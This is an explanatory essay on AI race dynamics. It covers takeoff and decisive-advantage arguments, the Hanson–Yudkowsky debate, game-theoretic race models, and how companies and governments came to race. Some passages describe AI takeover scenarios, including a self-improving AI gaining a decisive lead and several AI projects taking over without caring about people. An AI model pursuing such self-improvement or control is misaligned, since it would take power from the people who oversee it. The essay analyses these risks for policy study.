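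At first people supply nearly all the effort to improve the AI. Past a point Bostrom called the crossover, the AI contributes more to its own improvement than people do. In one example, which he offered only as an illustration, human effort alone doubles the system's capability every 18 months, because each improvement makes the next one easier. Once the AI adds its own effort, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. A rival on the same path but six months behind would by then have grown less than fourfold. The growth would slow as the machine neared the physical limits of computing, if not earlier.

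A takeoff that accelerates like this can produce a decisive lead even if it is not short. Bostrom imagined one that takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to finish. A project with a six-month lead would then finish three months before its rival reached the crossover. The same lead could be decisive in a six-year takeoff if most of the change came in the last three months. The lead therefore has to be compared with the length of the takeoff's fastest stretch, because the takeoff's total length can mislead.

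Imitation tends to narrow a leader's advantage, but Bostrom doubted that it always would. A laggard may be too far behind to use the leader's ideas, like a cyclist who has dropped too far back to be sheltered from the wind by the rider ahead. The leader may also stop leaks or sabotage its competitors. An AI that did the work itself would avoid the risk that employees quarrel, leave for a rival or sell secrets.

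### Leaks, small insights and the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Hanson had raised the main objection years before the book came out. In late 2008 he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expected a very fast takeoff, argued about it for weeks in blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange ("foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself very quickly).

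Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that makes tools for improving its own tools. It keeps the best ones to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He then turned to a similar real attempt by the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone what computers could do, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and his team had dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

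He then listed conditions that let the best competitor pull far ahead. The gap is wide if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if each win makes the next one easier. It is narrow if information leaks, if competitors share technical standards, or if they buy parts from one another, because the winner's suppliers then share its gains. Our form of life seems to have eliminated all trace of any other on Earth, but the pioneers of farming and industry gained much less over their rivals, mainly, Hanson thought, because information leaked more easily. He thought this was a good sign for the future.

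He also thought that futurists underestimate how much people depend on each other, since progress anywhere now relies on progress in many other places. To take over the world, a small group would have to improve its own technology without outside help, and that one technology would have to be enough to overpower everyone else. Gubrud similarly imagined self-sufficient states that need no trade because they have assemblers.

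Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought recursivity explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's tools helped people write and share documents, but people still had to do the research. A machine that does research can apply an improvement to itself at once.

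He worked through an extreme case in which one state is the first to run copies of human researchers on computers, with a lead of only one day, in a world that already has full nanotechnology. Within an hour the copies rebuild their own hardware and think a hundred thousand times faster than a person, fast enough to do about 270 years of thinking in a day. In the ordinary computer industry, a laboratory result that promises a 50 percent gain is only news, because nobody benefits until somebody builds a factory. If hardware could be rebuilt immediately, the same result might start an international crisis.

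The example depends on assemblers, as Gubrud's fifteen-minute doublings did, but Yudkowsky expected AI to be even more abrupt. Large stocks of computers would already exist when somebody discovered how to use them properly. Single insights would matter more, so the gaps between projects would be larger. Projects would also find it hard to trade improvements, because their machines would have little in common. He concluded that such technologies are naturally winner-take-all and that preventing this would take special effort. He did not mean that the winning country would necessarily benefit. Several AI projects might keep level, trade with each other and take over together without caring about people.

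Hanson disliked this way of talking. He wrote that any new technology can be described as a total war between those who get it and those who do not, and that a total war exists as soon as a substantial group believes in it. He thought governments had wasted a lot of money on technology races because they overestimate both the advantage of being first and the harm of others leading. Yudkowsky objected to the word "war" because a contest can have one winner without any fighting.

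The two were closer on one point than their conclusions suggest. Hanson granted that a group could gain enormous wealth if it suddenly made the last breakthrough needed to copy human brains into software, at a time when computers were already far cheaper than human wages. But he did not expect progress in AI to arrive in a large lump. In a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he cited research finding that innovation consists mostly of many small advances, with an occasional larger one. He also said that citations to academic papers show no such lumps in any field. This is better evidence than a thought experiment, but it comes from research done by people, and the dispute is about what happens when people no longer do the research.

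### Can a slow takeoff have a winner?

Many readers of *Superintelligence* accepted that a very fast takeoff would have a single winner but did not expect a takeoff that fast. In *Superintelligence 7*, KatjaGrace (2014) opened an online discussion of the chapter. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued there that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became a thousand times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces, and that even at ten thousand times it would command only a modest share of world output. He thought a firm with that much wealth was more likely to have its property confiscated than to seize everyone else's. But he allowed that if the ability to do AI research suddenly became the main source of power, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might end up with 90 percent. Another participant replied that a project would not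 need to match the whole economy if it could gain control of the right part, such as the leading armies.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) started from Christiano's own expectation that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress were 10 times faster, a three-year lead would be equivalent to those 30 years, and if it were 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would be. He estimated at least a 30 percent chance that some project could get a decisive advantage in such a world.

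Kokotajlo argued that a project can get ahead without innovating faster than everyone else combined. Each project can use everything that others publish as well as what it keeps secret, so the one with the most secrets leads. If the world publishes 100 innovations a month, and one project hides 6 of its own while a second hides 5, then after a year the first can use 1,272 and the second 1,260, although the first made only about 5 percent of the total. In this simple example the lead grows every month but stays at about 1 percent of what each project has. It becomes decisive only if the extra innovations speed up research, which Kokotajlo expected.

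He also did not expect secrets to leak 10 or 100 times faster, because the same kinds of people would be working in the same kinds of institutions. Even with spies inside the American project, the Soviet Union had taken four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. England had failed to keep its early industrial machinery at home, but he thought a whole economy was far harder to seal than a laboratory. A project would also not need to sell its discoveries to survive. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had never made a profit at the time, and its parent company kept funding it. If the laggards formed a coalition to share research, the coalition would be another project that might win.

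Kokotajlo's closing scenario, in which the lead has shrunk to six months, contains an arithmetic error. He equates this lead with 15 to 150 years of industrial progress, but 10 to 100 times half a year is 5 to 50 years. By his standard of 30 years, six months would be enough only if progress ran at least 60 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution. Most of his examples also come from before countries could destroy each other's cities within hours. A modern air force would easily beat one from 30 years ago, but it could not be sure of destroying every missile submarine. Kokotajlo said he was not very confident in the argument and that it showed only that a decisive lead might still happen.

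### Why states might accept the danger

If governments come to believe in a decisive lead, they have a reason to enter the race themselves. In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong described how this might happen. They were less worried than Gubrud about robot weapons, since a country slightly behind in drones can still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones. They worried about the pace of invention. A state might start a secret AI programme to get a few months of sole access to advanced systems, then use them to speed up all its other research. Its rivals would be only months behind in time but many generations behind in technology, and the leader might be able to disarm even those with nuclear weapons. The first five nuclear powers had tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so a lead of a few months seemed possible.

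Builders of advanced AI might have to decide whether a decisive weapon is worth a serious risk of killing everyone. The American government never faced that choice in the nuclear race. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first American atomic bombs, considered whether a test might set the atmosphere on fire, but their rough calculations made this look extremely improbable. An AI accident would threaten all countries, while the benefits of winning would go mainly to one, so each would take more risk than is good for all of them together. Those with the most optimistic estimate of the danger would tend to be ahead.

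Shulman and Armstrong thought that countries had more to gain from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, but that an AI treaty would be harder to get. AI research is hard to inspect because it needs only skilled people and computers, which every country has for other purposes. Other countries can also punish a state after it breaks a nuclear treaty, but they might be unable to punish one that secretly reached superintelligence first.

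Brian Tomasik set out a similar worry in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013). He expected the US military to take over a leading project at Google or Facebook, unless the military was already secretly ahead. Private developers might escape this if the takeoff surprised everybody, if they stayed hidden, or if they moved to a country that protected them. He asserted, without argument, that whoever built the first AI could take over the world. He also reported that when the philosopher David Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the United States would try to prevent dangerous AI, the consensus was no, because a foreign power would then build it first.

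Tomasik was unsure whether to publish his thoughts, because governments that read about an AI race might start one. He decided that the basic idea was already too widely known to contain and that early discussion would leave more time to negotiate. He drew limited hope from the record of arms control. He cited Ted Greenwood, who had found in 1986 that no agreement had ever stopped a technical change that the United States wanted and was able to make. But governments had banned chemical and biological weapons and blinding lasers. Tomasik also remarked that if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won, the race would be pointless.

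### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this last idea into a mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

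A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. Once the leader has chosen its safety *s*, the second team can do one of two things:

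- It can stay behind. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team.
- It can overtake. To do so it has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, so it succeeds with about that probability, which is worth *s* − *D*.

Staying behind is at least as good as long as *s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. If the leader is any more careful than that, the second team will take the risk and pass it. The leader can therefore afford a safety of at most

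*s* = min(1, *D*/*e*)

With a lead of 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Enmity *e* | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

The middle row shows how the limit works. If the leader raised its safety from 0.4 to 0.5, the second team would get 0.25 by staying behind and 0.3 by overtaking, so it would overtake. The first AI built would then have a safety of only 0.3.

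If the two best teams are level, *D* is 0 and the leader takes no safety precautions if there is any enmity between the teams. The danger is greatest when the race is close, and a long lead reduces it. Gubrud had feared long leads because the leader might attack, but the teams in this model cannot attack each other. The model covers only the risk of an accident, so it leaves out the terrible things a team with a long lead might do with an AI that worked perfectly.

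Armstrong and colleagues then asked what happens if the teams know less. They let each team's capability be a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is small, cutting safety can help a team more than being good at its work. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, even its own, and all *n* teams choose the same level of safety, *s*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/µ, and winning where it would have lost is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds *x* to the risk in the one case in *n* that the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), and if that number is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

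Their formulas give the following risks of disaster when µ is 2.

| What the teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In this table, more teams always make the race more dangerous. More enmity does too, except with two teams that know nobody's capability, who are completely safe at both levels of enmity. Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities also adds to the danger. Teams that know only their own capability take risks if they are weak, so disaster can happen only if even the best team is weak. Teams that know everyone's capability take risks whenever the top two are close, which can happen even when they are strong.

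It is never worse for teams to know no one's capability, including their own, but the other findings have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and µ is large, extra teams lower the risk, because at least one team is likely to be strong enough not to cut corners. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. If both µ and enmity are low, it is safer for teams to know every team's capability than to know only their own. With two teams, µ at 0.5 and enmity at 0.2, the risk is about 35 percent if they know both capabilities and 72 percent if each knows only its own.

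Armstrong and colleagues recommended merging teams, building trust between them and favouring kinds of research in which carelessness saves little time. The result about knowledge is harder to apply, because inspectors who check that a rival is taking precautions will probably also learn how far it has got, and the model covers only information about progress. Teams in the model also cannot make the agreements that inspections are meant to verify, although the paper mentions agreements as a way out of the race.

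### When careless developers spread

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that teams calculate the best response to each other. The computer scientist The Anh Han and several co-authors dropped that assumption in a series of papers that began in 2019. They used evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing well, so successful strategies spread. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues modelled developers racing in pairs towards a large prize. Careless developers move faster but risk a setback that wipes out all their gains.

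A simplified version shows what happens when the prize is close and earnings along the way hardly matter. Careless developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, and *r* is their risk of a setback. The prize is worth 1, and earnings are counted per unit of time, where one unit is the time a safe developer needs to finish.

| | Against a safe developer | Against a careless developer |
|---|---|---|
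| A safe developer earns | 0.5 | 0 |
| A careless developer earns | 1.5 × (1 − *r*) | 0.75 × (1 − *r*) |

Two safe developers do better than two careless ones if 0.5 is more than 0.75 × (1 − *r*), which is true when the risk *r* is above 33 percent. But if half the population is safe and half is careless, the average safe developer earns 0.25 and the average careless one earns 1.125 × (1 − *r*). Safe developers then do better only if the risk is above 78 percent.

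Between 33 and 78 percent, carelessness therefore spreads even though all the developers would earn more if all were safe. Han and colleagues found that regulation helps in this middle range. Above it, developers become safe on their own because carelessness ruins them too often. Below it, requiring safety slows everyone down and lowers their average earnings. When the prize is far off, income along the way matters more, and Han and colleagues found conditions in which developers are more cautious than is best for them as a group, so a government would do better to encourage risk.

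"Best" here means best for the developers' own earnings. A 30 percent chance of a setback may be a good bet for a company that can lose only its investment. If the setback also harms the public, regulation is justified at much lower levels of risk.

Later papers in the series compared kinds of regulation. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) found that punishing careless developers can slow them down but can also suppress useful innovation. In several cases, rewarding safe developers avoids this drawback. In *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022), Han and colleagues let developers choose whether to pledge to be safe, and punished only those who broke their pledge. This led to good outcomes across all the short races they studied. Nobody knows the exact risk in advance, and a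 regulator in such a scheme does not need to, but it does need to find out who has broken a pledge.

### What the models take for granted

All these models assume a race with a finish line and a large prize for crossing it first. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI has either, and the models cannot settle that question. If several developers can share the gains, or if the second to finish does nearly as well as the first, much of the pressure to cut corners on safety disappears.

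The models also assume that precautions slow development. Some do, such as months of testing before a release. But work that makes a system more reliable can also make it more useful, and a developer who causes an accident may lose months to the investigation. The more often these things happen, the less a team gains by being careless. No one had measured how much speed a team gives up for a given amount of safety, so the risks of 80 or 60 percent follow from the numbers chosen for the models and are not forecasts.

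Other simplifications could make the real danger larger or smaller than in the models. The modeled teams cannot spy on, sabotage or attack one another. Those in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety only once, so they cannot learn from a small accident before a large one. Han's developers can learn by copying success, but that kind of learning fits an industry with many firms and many races better than a contest among a few governments that may happen only once.

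In *Racing to the Precipice*, enmity depends on what a team thinks will happen if it loses. Two governments that each expect the winner to rule the loser will have an enmity close to 1. They will cut safety just as far even if the winner would in fact gain only a few years of better software.

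## How companies and governments came to race, 2015 to 2025

A company's reason for racing matters a good deal to anyone who wants to slow a race down, though it hardly matters in the models of the previous decades, where every competitor wants to finish first. A company that races for profit might accept a rule that also binds its rivals, but one that fears what a rival would do with AGI may keep going even when there is no profit in it.

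| Motive | What the competitor wants | What might make it slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | New income, or protection for the income it has | A rule that holds back its rivals equally |
| Fear of a rival's control | To keep anyone else from controlling AGI alone | Assurance that the rival cannot use AGI to dominate |
| Safety | To have careful people build AGI first | A more careful developer in the lead |
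| Prestige | Recognition, and the recruits and money that follow | Another achievement that earns as much recognition |
| National security | Not to be weaker than a hostile state | An agreement whose observance it can check |

Most competitors had several of these motives and preferred to talk about the nobler ones in public. Their private letters are therefore valuable evidence, and a lawsuit has made many of OpenAI's available.

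### OpenAI and the fear of DeepMind

In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that openly aimed to build AGI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he thought nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. The two men and several researchers launched OpenAI that December.

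The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails that became public after Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 for abandoning its original purpose. The emails are more candid than a press release because their writers did not expect the public to read them. But each side in the lawsuit chose which emails to publish, and OpenAI picked the ones on its website to discredit Musk.

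Musk feared DeepMind more than he envied it. In February 2016 he wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He gave no evidence that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, wanted to rule the world. As in Gubrud's account of states, fear that someone else might seek total power was enough to create a competitor.

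Prestige mattered mainly because it attracted researchers. Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). Musk wanted to announce $1 billion so that OpenAI would not sound hopeless compared with Google and Facebook. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits. OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. Two months later, Musk wanted a significant result within six to nine months to get the attention of talented people elsewhere.

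OpenAI's founders said they wanted many people to have powerful AI. Brockman said in March 2016 that if many AI agents had about the same abilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. But Altman's original plan was for OpenAI to build the first general AI, with a board of five people deciding how to use it in doubtful cases. That would have given OpenAI a monopoly, at least for a while. Ilya Sutskever, its leading scientist, expected OpenAI to publish less as AGI came closer, since an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware might use published research to build an unsafe system first.

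By 2017 OpenAI's founders had learned that the contest would be expensive. That June, Sutskever told Musk that an academic laboratory had once been able to compete with Google, but that the smallest useful computer cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger than before. In July, nineteen months after OpenAI was launched to balance Google, he listed what it needed, including an "overwhelming hardware advantage". He said that exclusive access to the designs of Cerebras, a chip start-up, would put OpenAI "far ahead of the competition".

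Sutskever thought the hardware for AGI might cost up to $10 billion, far more than donors were likely to give, so the founders discussed turning OpenAI into a business. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk demanded a majority of the shares, control and the job of chief executive. Musk wrote in an email that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly, and he described a later board on which he would have a quarter of the influence.

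On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk they could not accept this. They wrote that OpenAI's aim was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's worry that Hassabis could create one at DeepMind, a fear that had brought the partners together. For the same reason, they said, it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough.

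The motives are hard to separate. In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, which was why they had not objected to Musk's control sooner. Musk's own argument also changed, from a fear of dictatorship to a much milder commercial fear. In January 2018 he warned that everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance" and proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. He left the board the following month.

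OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it that summer. When Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in 2026, Altman testified that its founders had started it partly because they did not believe a single person should control AGI, however well-meaning (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury found only that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict does not settle anyone's motives. O'Brien (2026), in *Could anything but profit steer AI?*, noted that Altman and Musk agreed on the need for enormous amounts of money. Investors who supply such amounts expect a return, which gave OpenAI a second reason to hurry, in addition to the fear that had led to its founding.

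### A promise to stop competing

The 2018 OpenAI Charter warns that the last stage of AGI development could become a competitive race without time for safety precautions. To avoid this, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years.

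The clause addresses the danger that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled in *Racing to the Precipice*. A team that is content for a careful rival to win has no reason to cut corners to overtake it. But OpenAI would decide for itself which rivals were careful enough, and competitors seldom consider each other careful. It would also need to know how close a rival was to success, which the rival might keep secret. The promise also doesn't cover projects that OpenAI distrusts, which are the ones it would feel most pressure to race.

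The Charter also states that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge" of AI capabilities, because advocacy alone would not be enough to influence how AGI affects society. In practice this commitment was more demanding than the promise to stop, because OpenAI had to meet it every year, while the promise would apply only once, near the end of the race.

OpenAI also limited the financial prize, though it remained very large. The first investors in its profit-making arm could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so $10 million could return no more than $1 billion. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explains that the cap was meant to remove the incentive to pursue unlimited profit and risk deploying something catastrophic.

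OpenAI gave up its cap on investors' returns when it reorganised in October 2025. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that it also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. The principles it issued in April 2026 omit the promise to step aside, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes*, although the Charter stayed on its website. The new wording may not change what the company does. Removing the cap was a bigger change because it gave shareholders a claim on everything a decisive lead might earn.

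### Anthropic's case for staying near the front

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes the fullest case for entering a race to make it safer. It begins by claiming that very powerful AI may arrive within a decade and that nobody knows how to make such systems behave reliably. Some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, and some methods of controlling AI work only on large models. Researchers who study small models might therefore miss the most important problems, so at least one organisation that puts safety first must have large models.

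Anthropic warned that competitive races could lead companies or nations to deploy untrustworthy systems, and acknowledged that research done to improve safety might speed up dangerous technology. It had trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 but kept it for research, and did not release a version until the gap between Claude and the best public systems had shrunk.

Anthropic's argument for competing requires the company to be near the front, but it doesn't need to be first, and the winner doesn't need to take all. But a careful developer that keeps up with the leader can still make the race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a close second puts pressure on the leader whether or not the second is careful. For the argument to hold, Anthropic's research would have to reduce the risk from AI by more than its competition increased it.

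In *Anthropic*, his notes on the essay, Matuschak objected that it hardly discusses incentives. Founders, investors and employees would all have strong reasons to speed up, and he wanted to know why they would resist. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, claims that Anthropic's leaders had given investors and staff the impression that they would not push the frontier, then pushed it with Claude 3 Opus in 2024. Outsiders cannot easily check what was said in those private conversations. In public, Anthropic had written in 2023 that it did not wish to speed up progress in capabilities.

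Each developer could sincerely believe that it was the most careful one, though they could not all be right. Every founder who acted on this belief added another competitor to the race. Altman wanted someone other than Google to be first, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build AI in their own way. Musk started xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking all laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months.

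### ChatGPT and Google's search business

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that, within weeks, Google's management had declared a "code red" over the threat to its search engine, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had refocused many meetings on how to respond.

Google already had a similar chatbot, LaMDA, but had let only a small number of people try it. Companies had been cautious because such systems tended to make false or offensive statements, according to a January 2023 report in the Deccan Herald. Google now planned more than 20 new products for the year, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, returned to review the plans. In an internal presentation, Google put accuracy and safety first for its new chatbot search. It set a lower bar for its other products, where it would try to curb problems such as hate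 speech rather than prevent them. This does not prove that Google had lowered its standards, because the presentation compares those products with chatbot search, not with Google's earlier practice. The sudden increase in planned launches is better evidence that a rival had made Google willing to move faster.

Google mostly wanted to protect its search business, which brought in $149 billion a year. Losing even a tenth of those sales would have meant about $15 billion less a year. By comparison, Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI that January, according to Fortune (2023). Dasgupta and Stiglitz had shown in 1980 why a monopolist may find it worthwhile to act before its challengers do. Google had been content to wait until another company released a popular chatbot.

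Pichai announced Google's chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. An advertisement for it contained a factual mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Investors were punishing Google for looking both slow and careless. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance". A large existing market and a popular new product were enough to drive this rivalry, without anyone having to believe in AGI or a permanent winner.

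### What governments said they wanted

Governments had begun to compete before ChatGPT. In May 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's best player of the board game Go, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Two months later China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan's goals were for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It described AI as a new focus of international competition, and one of its stated purposes was to build a "first-mover advantage".

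Most of the plan deals with farms, factories, hospitals, courts, policing and defence. It set targets for the industry's size, including output of 1 trillion yuan (then about $150 billion) from the core AI sector by 2030. The motives were prosperity, security and national standing, and nothing in the plan depends on reaching AGI before America.

On 1 September 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever became the leader in AI would become "the ruler of the world". He added that he did not want anyone to have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge, but people who quote him often leave this out. Russia had few of the companies or chips it needed to lead, so the remark is better evidence of how leaders talked than of a Russian programme. Musk responded three days later that competition between nations for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world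 war.

Others were already predicting that governments would intervene. Hogarth's *AI Nationalism* (2018) argued that rapid progress in machine learning would unsettle relations between states and lead them to protect their own AI companies. The foreword to *A Candle in the Dark* (Nurkin and Rodriguez, 2019), an Atlantic Council strategy paper, warned that giving up American leadership would endanger the international order that the United States supports. Losing in this sense meant losing influence over rules and alliances, which is serious but much less severe than being conquered.

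Congress had meanwhile set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it, and his deputy was Robert Work, who had wanted the Pentagon to leap a generation ahead of Russia and China. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission declared that the United States "must win the AI competition". It recommended raising federal spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026 and staying at least two generations ahead of China in chip-making. The members included executives of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, all of which could expect to gain from such spending, though the members' fears about national security may still have been sincere.

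### Slowing the rival down

A country can extend its lead by slowing its rival as well as by moving faster itself. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies was no longer enough. He said America had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, a goal that, unlike a fixed lead, set no point at which the lead would be large enough.

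The Commerce Department issued new export controls three weeks later, on 7 October. They worked at several levels:

- They stopped sales to China of the most powerful AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, without a licence.
- They restricted the American machines and parts that Chinese factories needed to make advanced chips of their own.
- They barred Americans from helping those factories without permission.

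The department justified the rules by citing China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses, not a race to AGI. But large AI models need thousands of such chips, so the rules also held back Chinese developers, though imperfectly at first. A chip fell under the main rule only if it was both very powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia therefore sold China the A800, which computed as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. The department closed this gap a year later.

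Dario Amodei wrote in 2026 that Anthropic and many other safety advocates had supported controls of this kind, along with transparency laws, to keep options open until governments were ready to do more. The controls also weakened Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so its support alone does not establish whether safety or competitive advantage was the stronger motive.

The Chinese government accused Washington of abusing export controls to preserve American technological hegemony, and it invested more in making chips at home. As in other security dilemmas, a measure that American officials considered protective gave China a stronger reason to stop depending on the United States. The controls could make AI development either safer or less safe. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the limit on the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity between competitors. If controls raise the lead from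 0.2 to 0.3 but double the enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, that limit falls from 0.5 to about 0.38. Nobody has measured either quantity for the United States and China.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Until 2024, official American documents mostly described a broad contest over technology. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its first recommendation that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people at every mental task. Under the proposal, the government would give long contracts to AI, cloud and data-centre companies and prioritise their orders for key equipment.

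Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. Gaining power by being first need not mean that the winner takes all. Critics such as the journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission offered hardly any evidence that China had an AGI programme to race against.

In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*. It said the United States was racing for "global dominance" in AI and that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It proposed removing regulations, building data centres and power stations faster, and selling complete packages of American AI to allies. On this account, a country wins by having the most customers for its chips and models, and no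 single invention would end the contest.

The plan compares AI to the space race, which America won when it landed people on the Moon in 1969. That race had a clear finish, and winning it brought great prestige, but the Soviet Union went on to run space stations for two decades. Officials can therefore talk about winning and dominance without expecting the permanent control that Bostrom described, though foreign governments have to decide how literally to take those words.

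### Did talk of a race help to create it?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, raised this concern before most of these policies existed. They distinguished the dangers of an actual race from those of describing AI development as one. They argued that the description alone could encourage developers to neglect safety and governments to prepare for conflict, and they wanted researchers to help find ways of talking about AI that encouraged cooperation. They thought the language of a race also reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing ambitious goals.

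On 21 July 2017, the day after China published its AI plan, Musk emailed his OpenAI colleagues a newspaper article about it. He wrote that China would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and outlined a path from non-profit to company to government project. They had already discussed a new structure with Musk a week earlier because of the cost of computers, so the article only added a national reason to the financial one.

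Companies later gave the same reason in public. Even in its 2024 post about Musk's lawsuit, a domestic dispute, OpenAI said it was critical for the United States to remain the global leader in AI. When the White House asked for comments on the Action Plan in 2025, OpenAI argued that America would effectively lose the race if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted works and American ones could not. Companies that want fewer restrictions have an incentive to argue that any restriction would help China.

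Other critics doubted that "race" was the right word. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) expected many arms races rather than one, because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity and countries would use it in different ways. Holland Michel (2023), writing for Chatham House, listed a race among states as one of four common assumptions in AI policy that should be challenged, and warned that policies built on assumptions far from the facts are more likely to do harm. *Yellow Techno-Peril* argues that American talk of an AI arms race also draws on racial ideas about China and a supposed clash of civilisations. If so, some Americans may have needed less evidence to believe the worst about China's aims than about another country's.

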